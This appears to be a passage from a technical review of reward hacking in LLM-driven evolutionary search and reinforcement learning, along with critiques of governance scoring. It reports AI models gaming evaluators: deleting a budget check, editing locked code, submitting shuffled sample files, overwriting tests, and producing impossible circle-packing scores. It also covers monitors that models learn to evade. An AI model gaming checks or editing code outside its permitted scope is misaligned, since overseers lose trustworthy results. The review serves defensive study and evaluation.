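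The researchers added an assertion that stops the evaluation unless the number of positions equals the budget. They also restored the slice in both programs and tested them on the full benchmark with 88% of the cache discarded. One scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, while five existing methods scored between 42.2 and 70.6. So one of the policies behind the 95.6 was mediocre, and the other was worse than every existing method. Once a program keeps every token, its token scores no longer affect the result, so selection can't favor a good scoring formula over a bad one.

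The evaluator now also requires the positions to be distinct and within the text, and it treats any violation as invalid output instead of a low score. Policies that keep whole blocks of 20 tokens get a looser check, because the budget of 491 isn't a multiple of 20. As worded, this check would accept a policy that keeps every block. The paper separately proposes a check for outputs that cover the whole text, which would catch such a policy.

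### An edit to locked code

In a later run of 1,500 iterations, the model was not allowed to edit the function that chose the tokens. At iteration 1,073, with 83% of the cache discarded, the best program scored 90.7, about half a point below the paper's best policy. By iteration 1,264, another program had reached 95.6, but the model had deleted the same slice again, this time in the function it was not allowed to edit.

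The search didn't retain the honest program from iteration 1,073. The paper reports that program as the run's result anyway and dismisses the later score as a measurement artifact. It doesn't state whether the length assertion was active in this run. A working assertion would have rejected the program that got the later score, so the assertion was presumably missing.

The lock failed because OpenEvolve did not check whether the text being replaced was between the markers around the editable block. The model receives the whole program and replies with edits, each containing a passage to find and a passage to replace it with. OpenEvolve searches the file for the first passage and substitutes the second.

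The prompt was also weak. A comment in the program marked the function as outside the editable block, but according to the paper's account of the failure, OpenEvolve's default prompt only requested improvements to the program. Elsewhere, the paper says that the prompt included an instruction to modify the marked block, in which case the model did not follow it. Either way, OpenEvolve would have applied the edit. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, by contrast, describes the code around the editable block as "immutable boilerplate".

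The researchers estimate that rejecting edits outside the block would take about ten lines of code. This would have prevented the long run's failure. In the shorter runs, the slice was apparently in code that the model was allowed to edit, so only a check on the output could have caught the change.

They also propose adding a sentence about the markers to the prompt. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this would be enough. It measures how often AI agents take planted shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks, with and without a validity rule in the prompt. The rule lowered GPT-5.4's rate of reward hacking from 62.2% to 37.8%. For the other six agents, the differences were within the margins of error, and one Claude model hacked in 78.9% of runs without the rule and 73.3% with it.

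### How a hack spreads through the parent pool

A single hack can affect most of the programs that follow it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* uses the same selection settings for OpenEvolve and its own system, Vesper. The population has five "islands" of at most five programs each. The search draws 70% of parents from the top fifth by score and 30% from the rest. If it applies this split within each island, the top fifth is a single program, so a hack with the highest score becomes the parent of 70% of the new programs on its island.

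After every 50 programs, each island copies its best programs to its neighbours in a ring. If copies go in both directions, the hack can reach all five islands within 100 programs. OpenEvolve's prompts also include the three highest-scoring programs, so the hack may appear in the prompt as an example of success even when another program is the parent.

Another advantage of the cache hack was that its descendants inherited its high score. A new program with a different scoring formula but the same missing slice still keeps every token and scores about 95.6, while most changes to a policy that obeys the token limit risk lowering its score. The archive in that search grouped programs by length and by how much they differed from others, and kept only the best in each group. A policy that obeyed the limit could hardly replace the hack in a group, since it would have to score higher with a sixth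 of the tokens than the hack did with all of them.

When parents are chosen in proportion to fitness, a hack's advantage also grows with its inflated score. In Vesper's task, described below, honest programs score about 2.6 and some hacks scored more than ten billion. With 99 honest programs and one such hack, the chance of picking an honest parent would be about one in 39 million. Under rank-based selection, a hack that scores 3 has the same advantage as one that scores ten billion.

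### Enforcing the rule by construction

One remedy is to take the rule out of the program's control. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) does this in an environment built on a modified version of OpenEvolve. The task is to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of texts, where loss measures the model's prediction errors. The search may change any part of the training program.

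The database ranks programs by the average time per training step multiplied by the final loss, and lower is better. A program that redefined the loss as zero would get a perfect score. The environment prevents this by inserting its own loss function when it runs the program. It also inserts the training data, the test data and the length of the test sequences, overriding whatever the program specifies. The program can't change the masks that hide later words and other documents from the model while it predicts the next word.

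Jin and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions prevent the search from discovering improvements to the loss calculation, and suggest that future versions might instead verify that a new loss function is equivalent to the old one. The search still produced a faster program. After about 900 programs, the best one trained the model in 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the leading program at the time. Jin and colleagues don't report how many hacks the environment prevented, and they didn't run the search without the protections.

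The environment doesn't enforce every rule in this way. A program that cuts the time per step by 10% but ends with a loss of 3.44, which is 5% over the limit, gets a ranking score 5.5% better than before. Only programs that meet the limit count as results, so this one can't win, but it can rank above compliant programs in the database.

*Evo-Bench* (2026) protects its evaluator by limiting where the evolving agent can write. The agent improves the software around a language model and may read the expected answers and validation scores, but it can't change the programs that calculate the scores, which are in a separate framework. This stops the agent from altering a score directly, though it could still try to copy an answer into the software it can edit.

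The cache researchers could have used a similar design. The model would write only the function that scores tokens, and the evaluator would pick the 491 highest-scoring tokens, so no candidate could exceed the budget. The search would lose the option of keeping whole blocks, but this would matter little, because replacing block selection with token-by-token selection changed the result by only about 0.1 points in the paper's tests.

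### Removing flagged programs from the parent pool

Construction works only for rules the designer has thought of. Vesper's second agent reads each candidate's code to keep hacks out of the parent pool, and it can catch hacks the designer did not expect.

The test task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each setting had two runs with the same token budget. The inexpensive GPT-5.1-codex-mini did all the checking, even when a stronger model wrote the programs. These are the results without access to a database of earlier attempts:

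| Model writing the programs | Hack check | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

When GPT-5.2-codex had access to the database, the share of its programs that the check flagged rose to 16.6%. In Vesper's test, the stronger model was the one that produced hacks, whereas the cache researchers had expected stronger reasoning models to be more likely to respect an unenforced limit.

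Without the check, GPT-5.2-codex's highest scores exceeded ten billion. After the search, the researchers discarded all scores above 3 to find the best valid one. The circles can't cover more than the area of the square, so the sum of their radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Comparing scores with this limit during the search would have exposed these hacks.

The paper says that the check improved GPT-5.2-codex's result, but its table gives the same best score with and without it. The hacks evidently didn't stop the search from finding an excellent packing, perhaps because 30% of parents came from lower-ranked programs, or because the packing appeared before the hacks did. The check also used tokens, so the search produced a quarter fewer programs. The experiment shows that hacks are common with a strong model, but not that removing them leads to better solutions.

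The same principle can apply to the examples in the prompt. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) describes an evolutionary search for programs that run faster on graphics processors. Language models check new programs before evaluation, and later prompts include only programs whose results were correct.

### A fixed negative reward for detected hacks

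*Frontis-MA1* used a penalty while training a model for machine-learning engineering. On difficult tasks, rewards had stalled at a low level, especially for smaller models. A model would shuffle the contents of the sample file that shows the format for predictions and submit it as a solution. The researchers had another language model, o3-mini, inspect each program before it ran. If o3-mini detected a hack, the program didn't run and received a reward of −0.5.

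This penalty replaces the reward instead of being subtracted from it, so no gain can offset it. If Vesper subtracted 0.5 from a score of ten billion, the hack would still rank first.

The researchers applied the penalty in reinforcement learning and don't report how much hacking declined. Their evolutionary search improves or combines only programs with a positive reward and sends the rest to debugging, so a reward of −0.5 there would have much the same effect as removing a program from the parent pool.

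In reinforcement learning, a missed hack can matter far more than a detected one. The published method compares 16 attempts at a task to calculate how strongly to encourage or discourage each. If 15 attempts earn nothing and a missed hack earns a small positive reward, the formula gives the hack a value of about +13. If o3-mini detects the hack and the −0.5 penalty enters the formula like any other reward, the value is −1, and a larger penalty would not change it. In groups like this, o3-mini would need to catch about 93% of the hacks for the penalties to outweigh the encouragement.

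In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared penalizing flagged answers with dropping them from the training data. They trained a small model on coding problems where it could pass by overwriting the tests. When the monitor was a language model, dropping the answers it flagged worked no better than penalizing them. Light penalties did not reduce hacking. Heavier ones did, but with the heaviest graded penalty, based on twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs ended with the model producing only incorrect programs.

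### Missed hacks and false alarms

Reinforcement learning can tolerate some missed hacks because it responds to average rewards. Wong and colleagues calculate that with a 90% accurate monitor, a hack earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Training then favours honesty, even though one hack in ten escapes the penalty.

An evolutionary search breeds from its best programs, so a single missed hack may spread to later programs. Vesper's check flagged 26 programs per run in the setting shown above. If a search produces 26 hacks and a detector has a 10% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 94%. The descendants of a missed hack also face the check, but if the detector missed the hack because of how the code looked, it may miss them too.

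Random errors are therefore less harmful than consistent ones. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate. These did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training, partly because models learned to write hacks that the real monitors missed. In a separate task, where the hack was to fill biographies with invented facts, a classifier that read the model's internal activity caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged later.

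Neither the Vesper paper nor the Frontis-MA1 paper reports how often its detector was wrong. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested language models on 517 recorded coding sessions, of which 249 were harmless. GPT-5.2, the best model, had a macro F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, of 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. On a set with equal numbers of hacked and harmless sessions, a coin toss would score about 50%.

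The sessions contained subtle hacks, and newer models may do better, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often a detector would miss a packing score of ten billion. They do suggest that Vesper's second agent might be more accurate if it were given several programs at once to compare, which an evolutionary search always has available.

If a detector wrongly flags 5% of the programs that follow the rules, at random, the search loses about 5% of its useful candidates. The loss is greater if the detector tends to flag unusual code, because a breakthrough may look unusual. The right balance between false alarms and missed hacks depends on the detector's purpose. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that compares hidden tests, language-model judges and checks for edited test files, found that some methods are better suited to limiting the errors that hacks cause and others to finding every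 hack.

Evaluating programs before checking them for violations helps a designer discover false alarms. Vesper evaluates each program before the second agent reads it, so a designer can review the flagged programs with the highest plausible scores. Frontis-MA1 never runs a flagged program, so there is no score to show that o3-mini rejected a good solution.

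## Governance scores for choosing policies and constitutions in groups of LLM agents

A rule against manipulation has no exact measure, so the designer must first choose a number to represent it. A limit of 491 tokens doesn't require this choice, because tokens can be counted exactly even if an evaluator fails to apply the limit. Two systems from 2026 show how much the choice matters. One, Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance (CMAG), chooses messages meant to make a group of simulated agents cooperate. The other evolves the written rules that a group of LLM agents follows.

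### How CMAG chooses a policy

*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) tests CMAG on a network of 80 agents, in which a few "hubs" have many links and most agents have few. The agents follow formulas rather than running on language models. Each has a disposition to cooperate, a susceptibility to influence and an exposure level that rises when a message reaches it and then decays.

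Every ten steps, Llama-3.3-70B reads a summary of the group's state and writes an influence policy, which specifies whom to target, the theme, the intensity from 0 to 1, the timing and the type of claims. The program adds variants and some deliberately manipulative candidates to make six. CMAG then chooses in two stages:

1. A hard filter rejects any policy that has fear as its theme, makes claims labelled exaggerated or misleading, or exceeds an intensity of 0.80.
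2. A penalised utility ranks the rest. It weighs a policy's potential to raise cooperation against manipulation risk and pressure on autonomy. It also takes into account the integrity of the claims and whether the policy's stated justification matches its content.

The paper prints only one weight for the second stage, 0.6 on intensity. A follow-up with 30 LLM agents, *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (de Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate, 2026), gives a complete formula for its own version:

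score = c(0.5 + ι) − 0.9R − 0.6ι − 0.5 max(0, β − 0.55)

ι is the intensity, and c is presumably the confidence the language model outputs for its policy. R is a risk score that rises with fear, false claims, high intensity and delivery in a burst. The text around the formula doesn't define β.

Despite the 0.6 penalty on intensity, a stronger message can still score higher. At a confidence of 0.8, raising the intensity by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the first term and 0.06 to the penalty, for a net gain of 0.02. R keeps the intensity down. In a test on 2,000 synthetic sets of candidates, the hard filter alone chose policies with an intensity of 0.80 and a risk of 0.30, while the full method chose an intensity of 0.70 and no risk. A risk of 0.30 lowers the score by 0.27, far more than the extra intensity raises it.

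CMAG selects among candidate policies but never uses the winner as a parent for new ones, and the next prompt describes the state of the group without giving any scores. An undetected violation therefore can't spread through later generations the way the cache hack did. A designer who used the same utility as a fitness function would lose that protection.

### Whether the Ethical Cooperation Score is independent evidence

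De Curtò and de Zarzà compare full CMAG with a regime that applies only the hard filter and then takes the most intense survivor, and with one that simply maximises cooperation. They judge all three by an Ethical Cooperation Score (ECS), the product of cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness. These are the averages over the last 15 of 100 steps:

| Measure | Full CMAG | Hard filter only | No constraints |
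|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.873 |
| Autonomy | 0.985 | 0.960 | 0.867 |
| Integrity | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Fairness | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.888 |
| ECS | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.645 |
| Average exposure | 0.135 | 0.370 | 1.235 |

The unconstrained regime selected a fear-themed policy all ten times, while the other two regimes always selected a moral-themed one. De Curtò and de Zarzà conclude that cooperation without governance isn't inherently desirable.

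That may be true, but the ECS is poor evidence for it. Autonomy in this model is 1 − 0.18q, where q is the average of exposure times susceptibility. The agents had no way to show whether they felt more or less free. CMAG cuts every dose by 30% and raises the decay rate from 0.06 to 0.09 per step, which lowers exposure and therefore raises autonomy by definition. With the mean susceptibility of 0.55, the exposures in the table give autonomy of about 0.987, 0.963 and 0.878, close to the three reported values.

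The other two ethical measures seem to work in the same way. The paper gives no formula for integrity, but the loss of integrity is between 3% and 4% of the average exposure in all three regimes, even though only the unconstrained regime preferred misleading claims. The loss of fairness is about 0.22 times the average difference in exposure between hubs and the least connected agents. So the ECS appears to be cooperation multiplied by three numbers that fall as exposure rises. It is a second penalized score, and CMAG reduces the exposure that it penalizes.

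The ranking also depends on which measures the designer includes. Without autonomy, the product is 0.764 for the hard filter alone, 0.752 for full CMAG and 0.743 for the unconstrained regime, so CMAG no longer scores higher than the hard filter.

A regime that sends no messages would have been a useful comparison. Under the paper's formula, an agent of average disposition with no exposure cooperates about 65% of the time. If autonomy, integrity and fairness all stayed at 1, this regime would have an ECS of about 0.65, slightly above the unconstrained regime. Its ECS might be even higher, because cooperation in the simulation rose by more than exposure alone explains.

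The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the soft penalties. The average intensity chosen was 0.640 under the hard filter alone and 0.570 under CMAG, yet exposure was 2.7 times as high under the filter. The 12% difference in intensity is too small to explain this. Multiplying it by the effects of CMAG's smaller dose and faster decay gives a ratio of about 2.4, so the filter-only regime evidently had neither. Even with this help, CMAG's mean ECS over five random seeds was only slightly higher, at 0.737 against 0.726 for the filter alone, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

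### What the follow-up changes

In the follow-up, the agents are language models with different personalities, such as sceptics and conformists. They rate how far each message shifts their willingness to cooperate, and can react against the message. Over five seeds, the mean ECS was 0.163 for the full method, 0.167 for the hard filter alone and 0.011 without constraints. De Curtò and colleagues accept that the soft penalties added nothing to the ECS and that the improvement came from the hard filter.

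The unconstrained regime again scores near zero largely because of how the score is defined. Integrity now depends on the policy's label, with 1 for factual claims, 0.2 for exaggerated ones and 0 for misleading ones, so a misleading policy makes the whole product zero however the agents respond. When the researchers dropped integrity from the product, the unconstrained regime came out ahead by 0.012. They regard including integrity as a normative choice, which is fair, but the ECS can't then be used as evidence for that choice.

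The autonomy ranking reversed, with the unconstrained regime scoring 0.842 and the governed one 0.725. The new formula deducts 0.35 times the share of agents persuaded and 0.15 times the share who react against the message, so manipulation that repels an agent lowers the autonomy score less than honest persuasion that succeeds. Two papers on nearly the same system reach opposite conclusions about which regime protects autonomy because they define it differently.

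Neither study tested the penalties without the hard filter, so we can't tell whether the filter was necessary. Judging by the formula, it may not have been for these candidates. The policies chosen without constraints in the 2,000 synthetic tests had an average risk of 2.49, which would lower the score by 2.24 points, while the first term of the score can't exceed 1.5 if confidence is at most 1. The penalties alone would usually have rejected such policies. The filter matters more when a policy violates a constraint but has a small measured risk and a large gain.

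A more serious weakness is that the filter checks only labels. In the follow-up, the prompt for writing policies allows only "FACTUAL" as the claim type, and the program attaches the other labels to the manipulative candidates it injects. The model then uses a separate prompt to turn the winning policy into a short persuasive message with the same theme and intensity. That prompt doesn't mention truth, and no later step checks the message. A misleading message written under a factual label would therefore have a measured violation of zero, like candidate D. In Vesper, by contrast, the second agent reads the code it judges.

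The original CMAG experiment tested the labels only lightly. The filter rejected 23 of 60 candidates. All 23 exceeded the intensity limit, so the bans on fear and false claims never caused a rejection on their own. Neither paper reports asking people whether the chosen messages were manipulative.

### Evolving a constitution

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) breed constitutions in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. Each constitution is a prioritized list of rules in ordinary language, and it governs six LLM agents on a grid of 36 squares. Three agents collect wood for a shelter, and three collect stone and gems for a market. They can send messages, give resources away, steal and attack. Every ten turns an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least, so harming a rival can help an agent survive. Two agents remain after 40 turns.

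The fitness function is

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is the average completion of the two projects, V is the share of agents alive at the end, and C is the number of aggressive actions divided by ten, capped at 1. The Overseer limits V to one third, so S can't exceed 0.6.

The search uses OpenEvolve with three islands of ten constitutions each. It starts from a "Zero-Sum" constitution that instructs agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and protect themselves. For 30 iterations, GPT-OSS-120B rewrites a parent constitution, given its score, productivity and conflict rate. The search draws 30% of parents from an elite, 60% in proportion to fitness and 10% at random. Every five iterations, the best fifth of each island moves to the next island. The search also keeps constitutions of different lengths to preserve variety. Each candidate is tested in two simulations.

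The baselines were Zero-Sum itself, a constitution of three rules telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest (HHH), and one that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in a single attempt. The results are averages of ten simulations:

| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Sum | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| HHH | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
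| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The top rule of the evolved constitution, "Deposit First", requires an agent carrying something its team needs to deposit it at once. The last rule forbids attacks and theft unless another agent attacks in the same turn. Its stated reason, "Minimizing conflict protects score", comes from the fitness function, which penalizes conflict.

The comparison between Claude and the search is uneven. Kumar and colleagues describe Claude as knowing the objective, but their printed prompt has an explanation of the game without the scoring formula, and a statement that there is no explicit winner. Claude also had one attempt, while the search had about 90, with the score reported after each.

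The productivity figures are also hard to reconcile with the described environment. The two projects need 300 units, but an agent gathers only one unit per turn, and the six agents have at most 180 turns in total given the scheduled removals. The paper lists about 15 gathering actions per agent, or 92 in all, far too few for 91% completion. One action may move several units, or the program may calculate completion differently. The ranking may still hold, since the same program presumably scored every constitution.

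### Whether low conflict came from cooperation or from less interaction

The agents under the evolved constitution hardly interacted. Messages and gifts made up 0.9% of their actions, compared with 62.2% under HHH (an appendix puts the HHH figure at 42 to 45%). They may have avoided conflict by avoiding each other.

In the best run, conflict ended long before interaction between agents nearly disappeared. By iteration 4, the score was 0.147, about what the formula gives for 9% productivity, the usual survival rate and no conflict. Social actions still made up 29% of all actions then and 25% in iteration 18. They fell to 0.4% only in iteration 23, when "Deposit First" appeared. HHH also had no conflict, with far more interaction, and its second rule forbids attacks and theft. A ban seems to have been enough to prevent conflict in both cases.

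But the low conflict doesn't show that agents helped one another more. They worked in parallel and added their deposits to a common total, which the environment rewards because no project needs two agents to act together. The evolved constitution has a rule about sharing surplus resources, but gifts count as social actions, so agents must rarely have followed it. Another constitution, "Altruistic Helper", scored only 0.22 because agents passed resources around instead of depositing them.

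The entire gain over HHH came from productivity, since survival and conflict were the same for both. Kumar and colleagues argue that shared, specific rules make agents predictable, so they don't need to talk to coordinate. This is plausible, and one HHH example in the paper does show an agent announcing that it has wood when it could have deposited it. An equally simple explanation is that each agent can act only once per turn, so an agent that talks can't gather that turn.

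The conflict penalty probably helped the search move away from Zero-Sum, but no run set its weight to zero, so we can't tell how much it contributed. Attacks also waste turns and reduce survival, so the search might have abandoned them without the penalty. Kumar and colleagues checked 27 combinations of weights and found that the evolved constitution always beat HHH, which always beat Zero-Sum. This ranking was guaranteed because the evolved constitution has higher productivity than HHH and equal values on the other two measures, and HHH is better than Zero-Sum on all three. To learn how the weight affects the constitutions that evolve, they would have to repeat the search with different weights.

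With the chosen weight, a constitution could score well despite a good deal of violence. Each of the first ten attacks lowers the score by 0.02, which four more percentage points of productivity would offset, and further attacks don't lower it. A constitution with 91% productivity and maximum conflict would score 0.356 if two agents survived, more than the peaceful constitution that Claude wrote. If none survived, it would score 0.256, still more than HHH.

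### Language models as the source of fitness

Kumar and colleagues counted attacks and thefts, so they didn't need a judge. The count is exact, but it leaves out most of what people mean by bad conduct. For example, an agent that sends its rivals to an empty square with a false message receives no penalty. Penalizing deception requires something that can read the message and judge it, in practice often another language model.

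Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, test whether such a judge can supply the whole fitness function. In their system, MADE, one model breaks a request into separate requirements that a judge can mark as met or not, such as a chart having a title. GPT-4o judges each candidate, and the fitness is the share of requirements met. The search keeps a population of four, takes the better half as parents and runs for three rounds. GPT-4.1-nano writes the new candidates, guided by the judge's written criticism.

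On a set of software-development tasks, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% in the first population to 61.9% after three rounds, but the share of tasks with every requirement met fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. These percentages fit a set of 55 tasks, which would make the fall a change from two tasks to one that could be due to chance. Even so, a search for the highest average can improve many partial solutions without completing any, which is not enough for mandatory rules because they require complete compliance.

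The average also sets a penalty weight that nobody chose. If a request has ten requirements and one of them is legal, breaking the law lowers the score by 0.1. A candidate that breaks only that rule scores 0.9 and beats a lawful candidate that misses two details of presentation, which scores 0.8. If the model had divided the same request into 20 requirements, the penalty would have been 0.05. A designer could avoid this by making the legal requirement a hard filter and averaging only the others.

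Written criticism helps the search. On a chart-drawing benchmark, the score fell from 59.85 to 54.30 when the writing model received only numbers. This supports showing a model each violation separately, as LLEMA does.

The evidence on the judge is thinner. Zhao and colleagues had it score the same charts repeatedly, with added noise in the images or more randomness in its answers. Its scores agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of 0.93 and 0.90 for single ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But they didn't compare its scores with people's, and a judge that always overrates confident language would pass this test. On a benchmark of reasoning and other abilities, the score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, but the judge agent also supplied that final score, so some of the gain may reflect the judge's scoring biases.

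### Halting when every candidate breaks the rules

A score ranks candidates even when all of them are unacceptable. This helps a search that hasn't yet found a compliant candidate, but is dangerous when the system has to act on the top-ranked one.

*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to keep agents from doing harm while trying to improve their results. Before a task begins, the model writes three to five safety constraints for it. At each step, the model proposes five actions, combines good ones and mutates poor ones. It does this for only one generation because further rounds brought no clear improvement. GPT-4o then compares all the candidates and chooses the one that best balances safety and effectiveness. If all are significantly unsafe, it returns −1 and the agent stops.

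In one example, the user asks an agent to delete every task with "Test" in its title. An ordinary agent finds that one task is protected and tries to change that task's status so it can be deleted. In a similar simulation, an agent using LCO finds that other workflows depend on the tasks, so it stops and asks the user to remove the dependencies first.

With GPT-4 as the agent, the share of runs with unsafe behaviour fell from 22.2% to 7.0%. A second table, with results from testing the parts of LCO separately, gives 0.7% for the full method, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Another GPT-4 model detected the unsafe behaviour, so these rates depend on a judge too.

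The published tables don't show how many tasks the agents completed or how often they halted, so it is unclear how much useful work was lost to halting. Average helpfulness fell only from 7.57 to 7.28 out of 10, but the judge's instructions allow a score of 9 or 10 for an agent that stops for a well-explained safety reason. An agent that stopped too readily could leave its work undone, like the delivery plan that leaves every parcel at the depot. Stopping can also cause harm, for example halfway through a transfer of medical records, so a designer needs to specify a safe state to stop in.

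The agent can't halt in the study's second experiment, where it rewrites tweets to attract more attention and a Google service, Perspective API, scores their toxicity. Under the final prompt, GPT-4o may not choose "None", so the agent must publish the safest available text, however bad it is. With GPT-4, toxicity rose over time in 37% of runs with LCO and 76% without it.

Wan and colleagues checked the judge of actions against people. They gave it scenarios with several possible actions, and GPT-4o picked the one human annotators had chosen as correct in 92.5% of cases. They don't state the number of scenarios, but this figure and those for two other models (87.18% and 92.31%) are consistent with sets of 39 or 40. If GPT-4o got 37 of 40 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 97%. They report no similar check of the toxicity scores.

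As with Vesper's hack check, more candidates also give a judge more chances to make a mistake, and wrongly accepting one unsafe action is enough to make the agent act when it should have stopped. Wan and colleagues' results don't show this effect, since unsafe behaviour was 8.6% with an initial population of one and 4.3% with three or five. Their human check can't show whether the effect occurs, because every scenario included a safe and effective action. It tested whether GPT-4o could find that action, but not whether it would recognise that none existed.
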